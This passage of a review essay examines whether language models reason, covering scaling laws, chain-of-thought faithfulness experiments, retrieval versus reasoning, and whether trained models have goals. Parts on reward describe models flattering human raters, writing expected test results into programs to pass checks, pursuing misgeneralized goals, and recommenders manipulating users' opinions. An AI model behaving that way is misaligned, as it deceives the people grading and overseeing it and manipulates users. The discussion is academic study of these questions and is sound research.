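Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) review the work that followed in *Opening the Black Box*. Ye and colleagues (2025) found that models first memorise, then generalise to new combinations of familiar facts, and only much later begin to generalise to other facts. The second step of an inference remained the obstacle. Abramov and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary text often contains too few inferences per stated fact for models to move from memorising to generalising, but that adding artificial inferences can raise the ratio enough. This agrees with the storage argument, since memorising takes little storage when there are few inferences to memorise.

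The jumps also seem to occur in large-scale pretraining. According to Pan and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models go from memorisation to generalisation at different times for different parts of the data. If thousands of small skills each appear suddenly but at different times, average performance can still improve smoothly. A smooth curve for the whole model is therefore poor evidence that each ability developed gradually.

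Some researchers have looked for sudden reorganisation in a network's parameters. As some networks grow, their error on new data falls, rises and then falls again. Krakauer and colleagues reject this pattern as evidence of emergence because simple linear regression can show it too. They are more impressed by Guth and Ménard's finding that the statistical structure of an image network's weights changes form at the peak of the error. This change is in how the network represents its task, so a different scoring method could not produce it. No one yet knows whether anything similar happens when language models learn to plan a proof.

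### What the loss predicts

The emergence view would be much less appealing if researchers could forecast when each ability will appear. Their best forecasting tools are scaling laws. These formulas are fitted to earlier training runs and relate the loss to model size, amount of data and computation. In a simple version, the loss is proportional to computation raised to a small negative power. If that power is −0.05, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%.

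The loss is also related to what models can do. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compares 30 public models on 12 benchmarks and finds that their average scores rise almost linearly with their ability to compress text, which amounts to predicting it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

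However, even when average loss and average score move together, a model can learn an important skill without a visible change in its average loss. Suppose that one token in a million depends on some skill, and that learning it raises the probability of those tokens from 1% to 90%. The loss on each of them falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000045. The drop in loss from GPT-4 (about 0.91) to OpenAI's later model (0.76) is more than 30,000 times as large.

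OpenAI's experience shows the same limit. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese report on *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when they suddenly began solving them one after another, at a loss of about 0.76. Another transformation may come between 0.68 and 0.70, but nobody knows what the new abilities will be, and current tests may not cover them. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

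Open problems usually take many steps, so small improvements at each step could multiply to produce the burst of solutions. The burst could also come from some reorganisation inside the model. The loss curve alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The timing of improvements in the loss is hard to predict too. Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organisation METR, found a break in OpenAI's losses in February 2026. It looks like a phase change, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. It argues from OpenAI's public statements that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of research produced results at once. Because the curve plots loss against calendar time, a delay at the company bends it just as a change in the models would. gw does not claim to have proved this account, but it is probably the best explanation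 so far.

Pretraining loss also doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the gap more systematically in 19 reasoning models with public weights. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's loss and its release date. Together, loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of the best open models over the period.

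These figures make overall progress look quite orderly, but the release date is a proxy for everything developers learned to do after pretraining, and it doesn't show which of those improvements mattered. The forecast is also for a combined score, which a model could reach through better programming or better mathematics.

### Surprise and missing causes

A higher-level description can explain things that the training rule does not make obvious, as the emergence view holds. In Wang and colleagues' small model, "find the linking entity, then look up the second fact" predicts which questions the model will get wrong, without reference to individual parameters. This is a modest example of what Krakauer and colleagues ask for. Yet ordinary training produced the circuit, and weight decay and the mix of data largely explain when it appeared, so emergence in this sense is compatible with the sufficiency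 view.

Large models may be less suited to such descriptions. Krakauer and colleagues cite researchers at Anthropic who found that faithfully describing a model's mechanisms seemed to require an enormous causal graph, even in relatively simple contexts. By the scientific standard, this complexity counts against emergence, because a higher-level theory is meant to be simpler than the system it describes, though people often take such complexity as a sign of emergence.

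The argument's biggest error is to conclude that, because nobody predicted reasoning, optimisation cannot be its whole cause. Forecasters cannot say where a thunderstorm will form three weeks from now, but that is no reason to think anything besides physics governs the air. Grokking surprised the people who first saw it, and later experiments showed how to make it happen sooner. Whether a result is surprising depends partly on what the observers knew and what they could calculate.

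If developers repeated a training run with the same starting parameters, data, update rule, random numbers and rounding, they would get the same model, including any ability to reason. They would not need to add any other cause. But they have no way to work out the result without doing the run.

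## The case that the models retrieve rather than reason

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, agrees that ordinary training is the whole cause, but he doubts that what it produced is reasoning. To him, a reasoning model is a language model with more specific training, and "there is no extra magic", as he puts it in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*

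### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the models perform "approximate retrieval", which means they piece an answer together from many similar texts instead of returning a stored one. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. He compares the chain of thought to mumbling words to yourself to jog your memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they bring up something useful.

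Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, express the idea as an inequality. For a question T, there may be some additional text A such that

P(model solves T when given T and A) > P(model solves T when given T alone)

Training then teaches the model to write a suitable A for each question. A does not have to make sense to a reader to work, just as gibberish can get a chatbot to break its rules. The researchers who propose this explanation call it speculative.

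In the paper, which they presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, they mainly ask researchers to stop calling the intermediate text "thinking" or "reasoning". They consider the label wishful and poorly supported, and think it misdirects research and makes users too trusting. In one of their experiments, people who saw the intermediate text, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

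People often confuse the claim that a model's text is an unreliable report of how it reached its answer with the claim that the model does not work through the problem in several steps at all. Kambhampati and colleagues mostly argue for the first claim, and they allow that the text sometimes has a meaning readers can follow. Approximate retrieval is a bolder claim because it is about the computation itself.

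### Mazes with the wrong search attached

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used a task in which a program can check every step, because pages of informal English are hard to check for mistakes. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a log of an A* search through it, and the correct path. A* is a standard algorithm that always continues from the cell with the lowest total of the distance travelled so far plus the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal.

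The researchers then shuffled the logs, so that each maze came with the log of a search through some other maze. The path at the end was still the correct one. After training on 500,000 mazes without loops, the models found a correct path in this share of new mazes of the same kind:

| What came before the path in training | Correct paths |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% |
| The correct log | 79.9% |
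| Another maze's log | 83.3% |

On a second type of maze, with randomly placed walls, the model with shuffled logs scored 89.1% and the one with correct logs scored 56.2%. When the researchers shuffled only some of the logs, accuracy fell at first and recovered as the share of shuffled logs grew. They conclude that the logs' consistency matters more than their correctness.

Even models trained on correct logs sometimes wrote an invalid log and then a correct path. With randomly placed walls, 81.1% of the model's correct answers had a valid log. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised the model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered that share to 43.4%. The reward depended on the path, so training did not reward valid logs.

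This is strong evidence that intermediate text can help a model without describing how it finds the answer, but poor evidence that the model retrieves its answers. More than 10⁹⁰ loop-free mazes are possible, and the model had seen 500,000, so it must have worked out most of its paths from the maze in the prompt. It may have used the positions where it wrote the irrelevant log as extra room for calculation.

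A different test better supports approximate retrieval. Valmeekam and colleagues gave a model trained on loop-free mazes 100 grids where the start and goal lay in open space. A* solves these almost immediately, but the model solved only five and often kept generating text until it reached its length limit. On mazes like those it was trained on, the length of its logs correlated closely with the difficulty of the search. On mazes with randomly placed walls, the two were unrelated. The model's performance evidently depended on how closely a problem resembled its training data, as we would expect if it had not learned the algorithm itself.

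These were small models trained only on mazes. The researchers report broadly similar results on shuffled logs after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, but warn that this result is harder to interpret because the model's training data are unknown.

### Dots instead of words

If the content of the text doesn't matter, a model might do just as well with text that has no content. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this with a puzzle in which the model must decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For example, 15, 73 and 22 qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 5 + 3 + 2 both end in 0.

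On lists of 12 three-digit items, a small transformer that had to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, which is close to guessing. With a row of dots before the answer, it was right every time. The dots give the network more positions at which to compute, so it can check different pairs of items at different dots.

However, the network learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples showed written steps that it could carry out in parallel. When trained on dots alone, it scored about 71% on slightly longer lists, no better than when it answered immediately. Worked examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not help. This agrees with the theory of what a transformer can compute in one pass. Dots let it do more work in parallel, but they don't let it solve problems outside the class TC0, so they should not help it solve the shell game at every length.

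Commercial models of that period gained nothing from filler dots, but recent models do benefit from filler. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems without letting it write out any reasoning. It solved 45% of them, or 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were placed between the problem and the answer. With written reasoning it solved 90.6%, so filler produced only about an eighth of the improvement that written reasoning did.

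The gain can be larger on problems with a simpler structure. In *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), filler dots raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 on short systems of equations from 31% to 61%, though nobody had trained the model to use them. On sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. The researchers could also read intermediate results from the network's activity at the dots, and copying that activity from one question to another could change the answer.

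The model computes intermediate results while it processes a row of dots, even though the dots contain no information about the computation. Each added token gives the network another place to compute and store results, whatever the token means. This weakens an argument that Kambhampati and colleagues make about DeepSeek's "aha moment". They argue that a person's "aha" can mark a change of mind, while a model has no such internal state and merely has one more token in its input.

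### How much of the text affects the answer

Real chains of thought contain words, and Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step contributes. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer at that point, and recorded how much the probability of its original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

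score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

The second measurement can reveal a useful check, because a model that relies on a correct check should return to the right answer when the earlier steps contain errors.

On competition mathematics, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, scored 0.005 or less, meaning that altering them moved the probability by at most half a percentage point on average. The share was nearly 60% for the smaller Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps hardly affected its accuracy, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it.

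The result still means that a large share of steps matter. The score may also miss some useful steps, because it measures a step's effect on an immediate answer but not on what the model writes next. Suppose a model tries a method that fails, then switches to one that works. The failed attempt may score close to zero even if the model would not have found the second method without it. Such cases probably don't explain most of the low scores, though. When the researchers trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened solutions, its answers to new problems became a third shorter and it still solved 88% of them.

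Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether reinforcement learning makes models rely on their text more. They used two measures. Causal importance shows whether the reasoning affects the answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token k and recorded the probability pₖ that the model then gave to its final answer. They compared this with the probability p_T after all T tokens:

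importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model would give its final answer a probability of 0.9 before any reasoning and at every later point, the importance is zero. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the last few tokens and then jumps to 0.9, the importance is about 0.53, using base-2 logarithms.

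Sufficiency measures whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers deleted the answer from the text and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. If it gave the same answer both times, the reasoning counted as sufficient. The test is lenient because a text can pass with some steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks, including geometry, number puzzles and operations on grids of numbers, and rewarded only the final answer. The importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On some of the other tasks, the model's answers improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

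The researchers then trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, it did about as well as before, or slightly better. On the remaining tasks, the model that wrote out its reasoning was about 18 points more accurate. Whether the written reasoning matters therefore depends on the task.

Training can also change whether a model uses its text. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which importance and sufficiency were both close to zero. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a few worked explanations from a stronger model, with the final answers left out. With 64 examples, importance after reinforcement learning rose from about 0.05 to 0.4 and sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65. The model also became more accurate.

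In another experiment, the researchers used no examples and added either importance or sufficiency to the reward. Rewarding one generally improved the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. Sufficiency still improved when they also removed any restatement of the question from the reasoning, so the model had not just learned to copy the question. The model could evidently reach similar accuracy with or without relying on its written reasoning, and a reward for correct answers alone did not favour relying on it.

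### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence that the computation itself is limited comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). They tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

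In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode with versions that do not reason at length. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. On hard puzzles, both kinds of model scored zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Giving the models the algorithm did not help. The critic Gary Marcus, writing in Communications of the ACM (*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*), treated the result as further support for Kambhampati, who had found similar problems in OpenAI's o1.

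*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, blames the design of the tests. One of the four puzzles, ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Apple counted these cases as failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped on purpose, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models almost always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

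The objection about the river puzzle is decisive for those cases. The program is much less persuasive, because many programming textbooks contain one for the Tower of Hanoi, and a model that only retrieved could produce it too. Limits on output length don't explain all the failures, because most models failed before they reached nine discs, and 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 by Lawsen's own estimate.

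A simpler possible explanation for the failures on harder puzzles is that small errors compound over many moves, which is also the arithmetic behind abrupt jumps in test scores. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete the 255 moves of the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi without a mistake in only 8% of attempts. Compounding errors don't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, but a tendency to cut long answers short might.

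Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said models since GPT-5.5 do not have the problem, but the article gives no new test results. Kambhampati accepts that newer models get further, but he thinks every model has an "inference horizon", a limit to how far its training lets it follow a procedure, and that developers have raised this limit. Better scores on Apple's puzzles would fit either account. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test whether new models fail in the same way on much longer puzzles.

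### A proof that nobody had written

Mathematical results from 2026 are harder for the retrieval view to explain. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved the conjecture. No earlier text contained the proof, so the model cannot have retrieved it.

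Kambhampati does not dispute the achievement. "We are in wondrous times," he told Quanta Magazine. He attributes the success of current systems partly to ordinary software that often guides them and checks their output. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. But this explanation doesn't seem to apply to the unit distance proof. When the magazine asked Bubeck whether the model had used something like Lean, he replied that it reasons as a human would, and that humans don't use Lean.

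Bubeck also said that anyone could read the model's chain of thought, but OpenAI published only a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another of its models. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the original chain of thought faithfully recorded how the model found the proof. The proof is correct either way, and something in the model's computation had to produce it.

To cover this case, "retrieval" has to mean retrieving pieces of proofs and combining them. Kambhampati's description of models as stitching together plausible results, which someone can then verify, already allows for this. But most of the difficulty is in combining the pieces. If a proof has 30 steps and ten familiar moves are available at each step, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences, far too many to find the right one by generating sequences at random and checking them. The model has to prefer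 moves that suit the problem and what it has already established. Most people would call that reasoning, even if every move came from a textbook.

A defender of the retrieval view can answer that the model also learned from examples how to choose its moves. That is probably true, but mathematicians learn this from examples too. If retrieval includes general methods for choosing the next step in a new problem, it becomes another name for reasoning learned from data, and the retrieval view is then hard to distinguish from the sufficiency view.

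The retrieval view is more useful when it predicts failures. The prediction would be that a model's success depends more on how closely a problem resembles its training data than on how many steps the problem needs. The small maze model fits, since it could solve complicated mazes but not empty grids. To show the same for the unit distance proof, someone would have to identify the training texts that made the proof easy to find and explain why mathematicians who knew those texts had missed it.

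## What it means to say a model wants or is incentivised to do something

The goal view holds that an adequate account of a trained model must include what the model is trying to achieve. Researchers often write as if this were settled, as when they say that a model wants a high score. But saying that a reward "incentivises" some behaviour need not imply that the model has any aims. People use the word to make three different claims.

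### Three ways to read "the reward incentivises checking"

The sentence may describe the update rule. Suppose a model checks its work with probability p, and its answer is correct with probability a if it checks and b if it doesn't. Its expected reward is p × a + (1 − p) × b. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of checking, raising that parameter slightly changes the expected reward at the rate

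p × (1 − p) × (a − b)

On this reading, the sentence is true if a is greater than b, because the average update then makes checking more common. With p = 0.3, a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the rate is 0.021. If the model rarely makes mistakes and its checks mostly replace right answers with wrong ones, the rate is negative and the same reward makes checking less common. If the model checks only once in a million answers, the rate is about 0.0000001, so training barely changes how often it checks, even though a check helps as much as before.

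The sentence may instead describe the training set-up, regardless of which model is in it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define this kind of incentive exactly, using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. One point in the diagram is the decision, another is the utility (here, the reward), and the rest are other relevant variables. There is an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if changing the decision's effect on X, while keeping its other effects the same, would alter the expected utility under every optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility.

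Their example is a program that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the program may have an incentive to change the user's opinions, perhaps by stirring up emotions that make clicks easier to predict. The designers could remove this incentive by rewarding the program only for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Posts would still change opinions, but opinions would no longer affect the reward.

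Whether a model has an incentive to check its work depends on which of two accurate diagrams one draws. If the whole answer counts as one decision and the grader reads only the last line, no arrow leads from the check to the reward, so there is no incentive to check. If the decision is only whether to check at a certain point, and the model's later writing counts as part of the environment, the check affects the reward through that writing, so an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits, such as being unable to compare the strengths of two incentives. It also concerns optimal policies, so it does not show whether a real training run will find one.

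Finally, the sentence may describe a motive. It is then true only if the model checks because it expects checking to bring the reward. Such a model should stop if it learns that the grader deducts points for checks, while a model that checks out of habit might carry on. A model could also have this motive outside training, for example if a user promises a better rating for careful answers. DeepSeek's remark about providing "the right incentives" makes sense as a claim about updates or the set-up, even if the model has no motive.

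### Why a reward need not become a goal

In policy gradient training, the model's input usually doesn't include the reward. The reward is used only to update the model, which starts its next answer with slightly different parameters and no record of the score. In an influential essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that those computations may have been about something other than reward.

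Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the robot, strengthening the computations active at the time, which concern rubbish and bins. Later the robot may work out that the button causes the updates. Turner asks why it would then try to seize the button, since training has never strengthened any thoughts about doing so. A robot that cared about putting rubbish away would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually make the robot care about buttons.

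Turner strictly defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Reward and task completion normally come together during training, so we cannot tell from a high score which one a model would choose. Selecting models for reward also selects them for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot's target is the only red object in the room, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the target. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim in life.

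The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end and the only reward came from collecting it. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently.

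Counting coins alone would have hidden this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent trained in the same way on 100,000 levels still collected the displaced coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50% because the coin often lay on the way. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The reward incentivised collecting the coin, in the sense of the word that describes the training set-up, because nothing else earned any reward. The updates strengthened running right just as much as seeking coins, because both produced the same behaviour in those levels. The agent ended up pursuing whichever was easier for the network to learn. More varied training changed the outcome. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of each level went on to find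 coins anywhere.

### How a model could come to pursue reward

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, objected in the comments on Turner's essay that if a model understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour the reward-seeking policy over time. The two policies score the same only if the grader never makes mistakes, and real graders do make them. For example, a human rater might slightly prefer a confident answer to a correct one, and a model that thinks about the rater can exploit this on every question.

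Turner's supporters can reply that training can strengthen a behaviour only after the model has tried it. A model that already pursues the task might avoid trying the actions that would train it to pursue reward. This reply seems fair when reward-seeking would require something drastic, such as seizing a reward button. It is weaker when reward-seeking requires only flattering a rater, which a model may do by accident thousands of times.

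A second objection is that some algorithms do choose their actions by predicted reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches possible continuations and favours moves that lead to the best predicted result. In 2023, Turner added a note that his essay concerns policy gradient methods without this kind of planning, so AlphaZero is not a counterexample.

A simple training rule can produce a network that does something more sophisticated than the rule itself. For example, a network might choose between two levers, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with a 2% chance that they swap before each pull. A network that receives no information about past payouts can only learn to prefer one lever, and after a swap it needs further training to change its preference. If the network can read the history of its choices and payouts, policy gradient can teach it to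 use that history. The best strategy after a long winning run is to change levers after three failures in a row, because by then there is about a 68% chance that the levers have swapped. The network can do this with its parameters frozen. The update rule doesn't refer to levers or swaps, but it has produced a procedure that tracks reward and switches levers to get more of it.

The argument about unseen scores doesn't cover this example, because the network receives the reward as input. Language models that work as agents are often in a similar position. They run tests, read the results and try again, so their input includes something very close to their score.

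Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analysed what happens when developers start from a pretrained language model, and in December 2025 he conceded that this matters. He had assumed that a system would learn what reward is only after it had formed other aims, too late for reward to become its main one. But language models are trained on text about graders and reinforcement learning before they receive any reward, so reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did before, although he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one unprompted. He also distinguishes reward optimisers from models that cheat on a task, for instance by writing the expected test results straight into a program. Such a model has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but it may not be aiming for the reward signal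 itself.

### What goal-talk adds

If we describe the CoinRun agent as trying to reach the right-hand end of the level, we can predict what it will do on a new level. Describing it as overfitted to its training levels is also correct, but doesn't give us that prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it would believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. Chess players do this when they expect a computer to take an undefended queen, although they know nothing about its code.

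Dennett regarded such goals as more than convenient fictions. He thought the predictions succeed because they pick up real patterns in behaviour that a description in terms of smaller parts would miss, as Shevlin (2026) explains in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held the stricter view that beliefs and desires are internal structures that cause behaviour and whose parts can be recombined to form new thoughts. A model could therefore meet Dennett's standard for wanting something but not Fodor's, and no observation of its behaviour would settle whether it wants that thing.

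Dennett's standard is easy to meet, which makes it less useful for telling goals from habits. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A falling rock does not qualify, because it would fall the same way whatever it was about to hit.

Some systems adapt to a change only if they are retrained. If developers moved the coin to the left-hand end and trained the CoinRun agent again, it would learn to run left. The agent and its training process together therefore adapt to where the coin is, but the finished agent, with its parameters fixed, does not. The lever network adapts without retraining. So does a language model that stops using a command after reading in its instructions that the command now deletes files instead of copying them. Attributing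 a goal to a finished model requires evidence that it adapts without retraining, because adaptation through retraining may be due entirely to the training process.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) say that a language model has beliefs and desires only if it represents the world internally and has stable dispositions to act. They are confident that language models meet the first requirement. They collect five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet them all: the internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, influence behaviour, support sensible reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and result from some process of selection.

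One of their main examples is the network trained on Othello moves. A second program, given only the network's internal activity, classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered that activity to change the colour of a square, the network's moves changed to fit the altered board. But Krakauer and colleagues doubt that the network relies on this representation of the board, which makes the example less secure.

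Goldstein and Levinstein consider the second part open. Slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting goal. They offer two possible answers. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own aims, so that one instance wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a single aim, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied behaviour, and the model might sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

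The first answer is plausible but limited, because a goal that lasts for one conversation cannot help to predict the next. The second could explain almost any inconsistency unless someone specifies in advance what would please the user. The behavioural evidence comes largely from GPT-3 and GPT-4 in economic games. In one game, a player proposes how to split some money and another accepts or refuses. GPT-3 proposed more generous splits if it had previously been the one to accept or refuse, while GPT-4's proposals stayed the same. This suggests some sensitivity to the other player's position but not much more, and it is weak evidence about agents that work on one task for hours.

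### Does a mechanism make the goal redundant?

A common argument against saying that language models want or are incentivised to do things is that we already know what they do. They multiply matrices and predict the next token, so there is nothing left for a goal to explain.

The vision scientist David Marr gave the usual reason for rejecting this kind of argument. He distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information: what it does and why (the computational level), the steps it takes (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that perform those steps (the implementational level). A pocket calculator adds numbers by adding digits and carrying, and its transistors perform these steps. The fact that it uses transistors doesn't mean it isn't really adding.

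Shevlin applies the same point to language models. Fully describing a model as matrix multiplication leaves open whether it can also be truly described as having beliefs and desires. If the first description ruled out the second, a complete description of neurons would show that people have no beliefs either. But he notes that Marr's scheme has no psychological level, so it cannot prove that language models have one. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a related mistake they call the redescription fallacy, in which people infer that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that developers trained it to predict tokens. This confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does, and it ignores the training after pretraining.

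Shevlin does find something useful in the redundancy argument. He calls some psychological concepts deep because they depend on how a system works inside. For example, about 4% of people report that they have no mental images, yet they can still tell whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. We conclude that they solve the problem without mental images, rather than with an unusual kind of mental image, so having mental images must mean more than being able to do the tasks that images help with. Pain and nausea are probably deep too, and how a language model works gives us good reason to doubt that it has them.

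Shevlin considers belief and desire shallow, meaning that we attribute them mainly on the basis of stable patterns of behaviour. We could attribute them to intelligent aliens without knowing anything about their biology. If this is right, no fact about matrix multiplication can by itself show that a model wants nothing. But Fodor would deny that desire is shallow, so Shevlin's distinction clarifies the disagreement but does not settle it.

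A different kind of redundancy is harder to dismiss, which is that training explains very well why language models often say they want or feel things. People constantly write such sentences, so we would expect a model to produce them whether or not they were true. Shevlin mentions a Claude model that ran a small vending business in Anthropic's offices and announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". The same doubt applies to a chain of thought that contains "I want to get this right". The sentence may be true, but it is poor evidence on its own, because the model's training data contains many like it.

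This objection applies to what models say about themselves, but not to goals that people infer from a model's behaviour across many situations, as with the CoinRun agent, which doesn't produce language.

### Reading goals from the inside

If behaviour is ambiguous and self-reports are unreliable, the obvious solution seems to be to look inside the network. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes a research programme for this. Its long-term aim is a "thought logger", a system that would use the computational facts about a model to list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move.

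The concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a plan to kill humans and in a rule against it, so finding which concepts are active would not be enough to tell what a model wants. Even finding a complete proposition would not be enough, because a model that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or want one to happen. Chalmers decides what a state represents by combining two principles found in many philosophical theories, one based on what normally causes the state and the other on what the state then does. He avoids the question of whether models have minds by using "goal" in a broad sense that covers even a thermostat, which registers 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70.

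Current methods are far from this. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised travellers who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when the researchers began a sentence with "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower, so the edit had changed something narrower than a belief. Researchers use methods like this one to look for beliefs and knowledge, and Chalmers only suggests how someone might extend them to goals.

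Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that findings about a model's internals cannot identify such attitudes without much more evidence about behaviour. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for practical purposes. An engineer may design a bridge as if every lane will be full of lorries, without believing it will ever happen. Inside a network, a belief and an acceptance could look the same, because both guide what the model does and fit with its other assumptions. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the situation. A belief should respond to new evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change, while an acceptance should change with the stakes.

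Friedman and Duede find the same problem with intentions. Research on how a model writes rhyming couplets found that the model represents a rhyme word in advance, but that an alternative word continues to influence the line. One philosopher took this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its choice the way people are committed to their intentions. Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people also keep a plan B in mind and choose a plan A that leaves it open, so the internal evidence fits both interpretations.

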